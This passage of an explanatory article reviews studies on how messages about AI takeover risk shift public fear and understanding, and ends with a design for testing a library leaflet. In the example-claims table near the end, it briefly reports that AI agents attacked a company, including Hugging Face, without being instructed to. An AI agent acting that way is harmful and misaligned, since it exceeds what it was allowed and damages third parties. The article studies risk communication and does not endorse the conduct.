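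Hoes and Gilardi also don't report how the headlines about AI's benefits affected fear of catastrophe, though those headlines are the closest thing in the study to a calming message. They have published their data, so another researcher could estimate this effect with little work.

In every group, people rated present harms as more likely than existential ones. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi sensibly concludes that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

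### A hopeful text that still raised concern

An experiment by Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, came closer to testing reassurance. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) describes the experiment, which involved 1,200 Americans. One group read nothing about AI. The other three each read a version of an article explaining that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe if people misuse them or they get out of control. The "fear" version covered only the dangers, the "hope" version emphasised promising work to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

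Everyone then rated the risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fear article raised the ratings most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. Readers of the fear article chose 1 a third as often as people who read nothing, and 9% of them chose 7, compared with 2% of those who read nothing.

Describing solutions made the warning less alarming, but it didn't leave people calmer than they would have been without any article. This isn't very surprising, because most people don't spend their days thinking about AI takeover, and even a hopeful article draws their attention to the danger. A speaker who raises takeover with an audience that came to hear about jobs may frighten them a little, even if the talk ends hopefully. People who are already frightened might react quite differently, but the experiment didn't examine them separately.

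Compared with readers of the fear article, readers of the hopeful article also found what they read more credible and expected regulation to be more effective. All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no clear difference between them.

Johanna asks readers to treat the results with caution because the study tested too many things without firm predictions. It also used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain part of the result. Neither a rating of 1 nor a rating of 7 is a mistake that an article can correct, so the experiment can show which text alarmed people most but not which left them best informed.

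### An hour with one speaker

An audience at Harvard in March 2026 heard a much more forceful case. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about why superintelligence would kill everyone. Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had collected from colleagues, and the audience had another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares polled the roughly 180 attendees anonymously before and after the event, and could match both sets of answers for 89 people.

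People estimated the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment by choosing one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. Kestin and Soares averaged the midpoints of the chosen ranges, and this average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Estimates changed most among people who had known least about the subject.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
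|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone, including one who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 points |

Most of the audience (61%) didn't change their answer. The row for experts provides almost no evidence, because the 20% who lowered their estimates were only two people.

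The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they were already far more worried than AI researchers before Soares spoke. People who think the idea is silly mostly didn't come, and they might have reacted with irritation or not at all. About half of those who came are missing from the results.

Soares gave the talk and also co-wrote the paper about its effect, and he wants people to take the risk more seriously. His role matters more for the interpretation than for the numbers, because the calculations are simple, a recording of the event is public, and the paper acknowledges self-selection and the pressure people may have felt to agree with the speaker. People also became surer of their estimates, by 0.30 points on a five-point scale overall and by 0.80 among those who had known a little. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sense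 of "greater clarity". But researchers disagree widely and nobody can check who is right, so a newcomer who becomes much surer within an hour may be overconfident.

The gap between newcomers and others may be smaller than it looks, because people rated their earlier familiarity only after the event. Someone impressed by Soares might have decided in hindsight that they had known very little. There was no comparison group, and no later poll to show whether the change lasted.

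### Getting people to act

Campaigners look for messages that mobilise people rather than calm them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages would move the public to demand regulation of AI. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

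Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and asked which would be most and which least likely to make them do something such as sign a petition. Each person saw each message about three times on average (15 × 4 ÷ 18), alongside varying sets of other messages. Because people had to choose, they couldn't rate every message as very important.

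Of the six themes, jobs and children ranked highest and existential risk ranked last overall. The paper's abstract says existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the paper's results it ranked last or second to last in most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Someone can find a message terrifying and still not sign a petition, so this isn't evidence that people don't fear extinction. The method also only compares messages with one another, so the ranking could have been the same whether all 18 had frightened people badly or none had.

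Three messages are also weak evidence about a theme. One unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the overall mental health score, and a clumsy line about extinction could have lowered the extinction score in the same way. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death and struggle with dangers they have never experienced, but acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations directly for AI.

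Communicators can still learn from the ranking that an audience may respond much more to a talk about jobs or children than to one about takeover, even if they say in a poll that both worry them. But the message that works best for a campaigner could inform people poorly. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that stories of teenagers' suicides after conversations with chatbots make such deaths seem more common than they may be, yet they recommend this kind of story because it gets attention.

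### A weekend of discussion

In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a cross-section of the public and give them balanced briefing papers. The participants discuss the subject in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other, and then the researchers survey them again. This process is slow and expensive, but probably the best existing model for a conversation that informs people without steering them.

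*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes one such poll about chatbots, which Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran with Meta in October 2023. In it, 1,545 people in four countries discussed matters such as whether chatbots should seem human. Another 1,108 people answered the surveys without joining the discussions. The table shows the changes among those who joined.

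| Country | "AI has a positive impact", before | After | Rise in agreement that chatbots repeat biases in their training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | 2.9 points |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | 3.9 points |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | More than 11 points |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | More than 11 points |

People became more positive about AI and also more likely to accept a well-supported criticism of it, which is roughly what a communicator should hope for. But this is only one criticism, and not every change looks like better judgement. In Brazil, the statement that lost the most support was that chatbots increase the spread of fake news, a worry that isn't obviously mistaken.

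Meta sells AI, so it had an interest in the outcome, although an advisory committee checked the briefing papers. Fewer than one in ten of the people YouGov interviewed for the project took part. Many participants also tried the technology around that time. In the United States, the share who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 59.5% to 71.3%. Using a chatbot, rather than the discussion, may have made them view AI more favorably.

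According to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*, the shift towards a positive view was especially notable among people who had been unfamiliar with AI. Newcomers also moved most at the Harvard event, but towards alarm. The two events involved very different people and different questions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that newcomers tend to move in whichever direction an event leads them. If so, a large shift in opinion is a sign that the event was persuasive, but little evidence of whether it was accurate.

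Later deliberations have had similar results. In October 2024, about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that people in several countries became much more positive about AI. The organisers also tested participants' knowledge, as any test of a calming message should. Participants understood some facts about AI better afterwards but still found technical ones difficult, such as why models produce false information.

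In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed what AI agents should do, in a forum with Meta, Microsoft and four other companies. Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI* reports that they favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but were open to those with safeguards such as requiring the agent to ask for approval before finishing an action. People seem to accept a risk more readily when they can see what limits it, which may help anyone writing about safeguards.

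In an experiment by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues, summarised in Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, people who learned about specific uses of AI in decision-making became more supportive of them. The experiment had a control group and surveys before and after, so it is better evidence that learning has an effect than the surveys comparing people who already know more about AI with those who know less. But supporting a particular use of AI doesn't rule out fearing takeover. A person could be happy for AI to help process benefit claims and still think that a superintelligence would be a disaster.

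### A simple test

Suppose a city library has written a one-page leaflet about AI takeover and wants to know whether it reduces unfounded fear. The library should randomly assign people to read either the leaflet or a page of the same length on another topic, such as recycling. If people chose which to read, the calmer ones might pick the leaflet. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, so the library doesn't need to ask people about their fear beforehand, which would make them think about takeover.

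Afterwards, both groups rate how far they accept a list of claims, from 0 to 100. The list should include reassuring claims as well as alarming ones:

| | Alarming | Reassuring |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | "AI agents have attacked a company although nobody told them to." | "OpenAI shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face." |
| **Unsupported** | "AI systems already run the government in secret." | "AI agents always stay within the limits that people set." |

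A leaflet that dismissed the subject as hype might reduce belief in the claim about secret government. It would probably also persuade people that agents always stay within their limits, and the library would not find this out unless it also tested the reassuring claims. Three or four claims of each kind are better than one, because a single claim may be oddly worded. Somebody outside the library should check which claims are supported, since staff may be tempted to classify the ones they agree with as supported.

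Each person's discernment score is their average rating for the supported claims minus their average for the unsupported ones. The leaflet's effect is the difference between the two groups' average scores. The library should decide on this calculation before it sees any answers.

The test can also measure how afraid people are, provided a rise in fear isn't counted as a failure. Someone who learns that OpenAI took a week to connect its agents with the attack may be both better informed and more worried. Asking people whether the leaflet changed their minds is much less useful. In a pilot by Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, 79% of people who had spent about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks said they had become more concerned. Some surely had, but they had to remember what they thought three minutes earlier, and they could easily guess which answer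 he hoped for.

The library should ask the questions again two to four weeks later. In one study of medical reassurance, anxious patients were worrying again within a day, and a leaflet's effect may fade as quickly.

The number of people depends on how small an effect the library wants to detect. Researchers usually express this as a standardised difference, which is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. If scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, a standardised difference of 0.2 is five points. The effects of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines on perceived capability would be about that size if answers on their five-point scale had a standard deviation of about 1.2. The usual formula is:

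people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² = 392

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold for significance. The 0.84 comes from a power of 80%, which means the test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size if the leaflet has one. So the library needs about 390 people in each group, or 780 altogether. If three in ten don't return for the follow-up, it needs to start with about 560 per group. Detecting an effect half as large would require four times as many people.

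Few libraries can recruit 780 people, though a health service, newspaper or government department could do so online. A speaker with an audience of 60 can give a random half the questionnaire before the talk and the other half afterwards. With 30 people in each group, this will reliably detect only a large standardised difference, of about 0.7 or more. The speaker will probably learn more by asking a few people to explain the message in their own words. In their study of human-like wording, Hou and colleagues gave some people a "Doomsday" text and had everyone write about AI before and after reading. If three of ten people write that the leaflet says takeover is impossible, that is enough evidence that the library needs to rewrite it.
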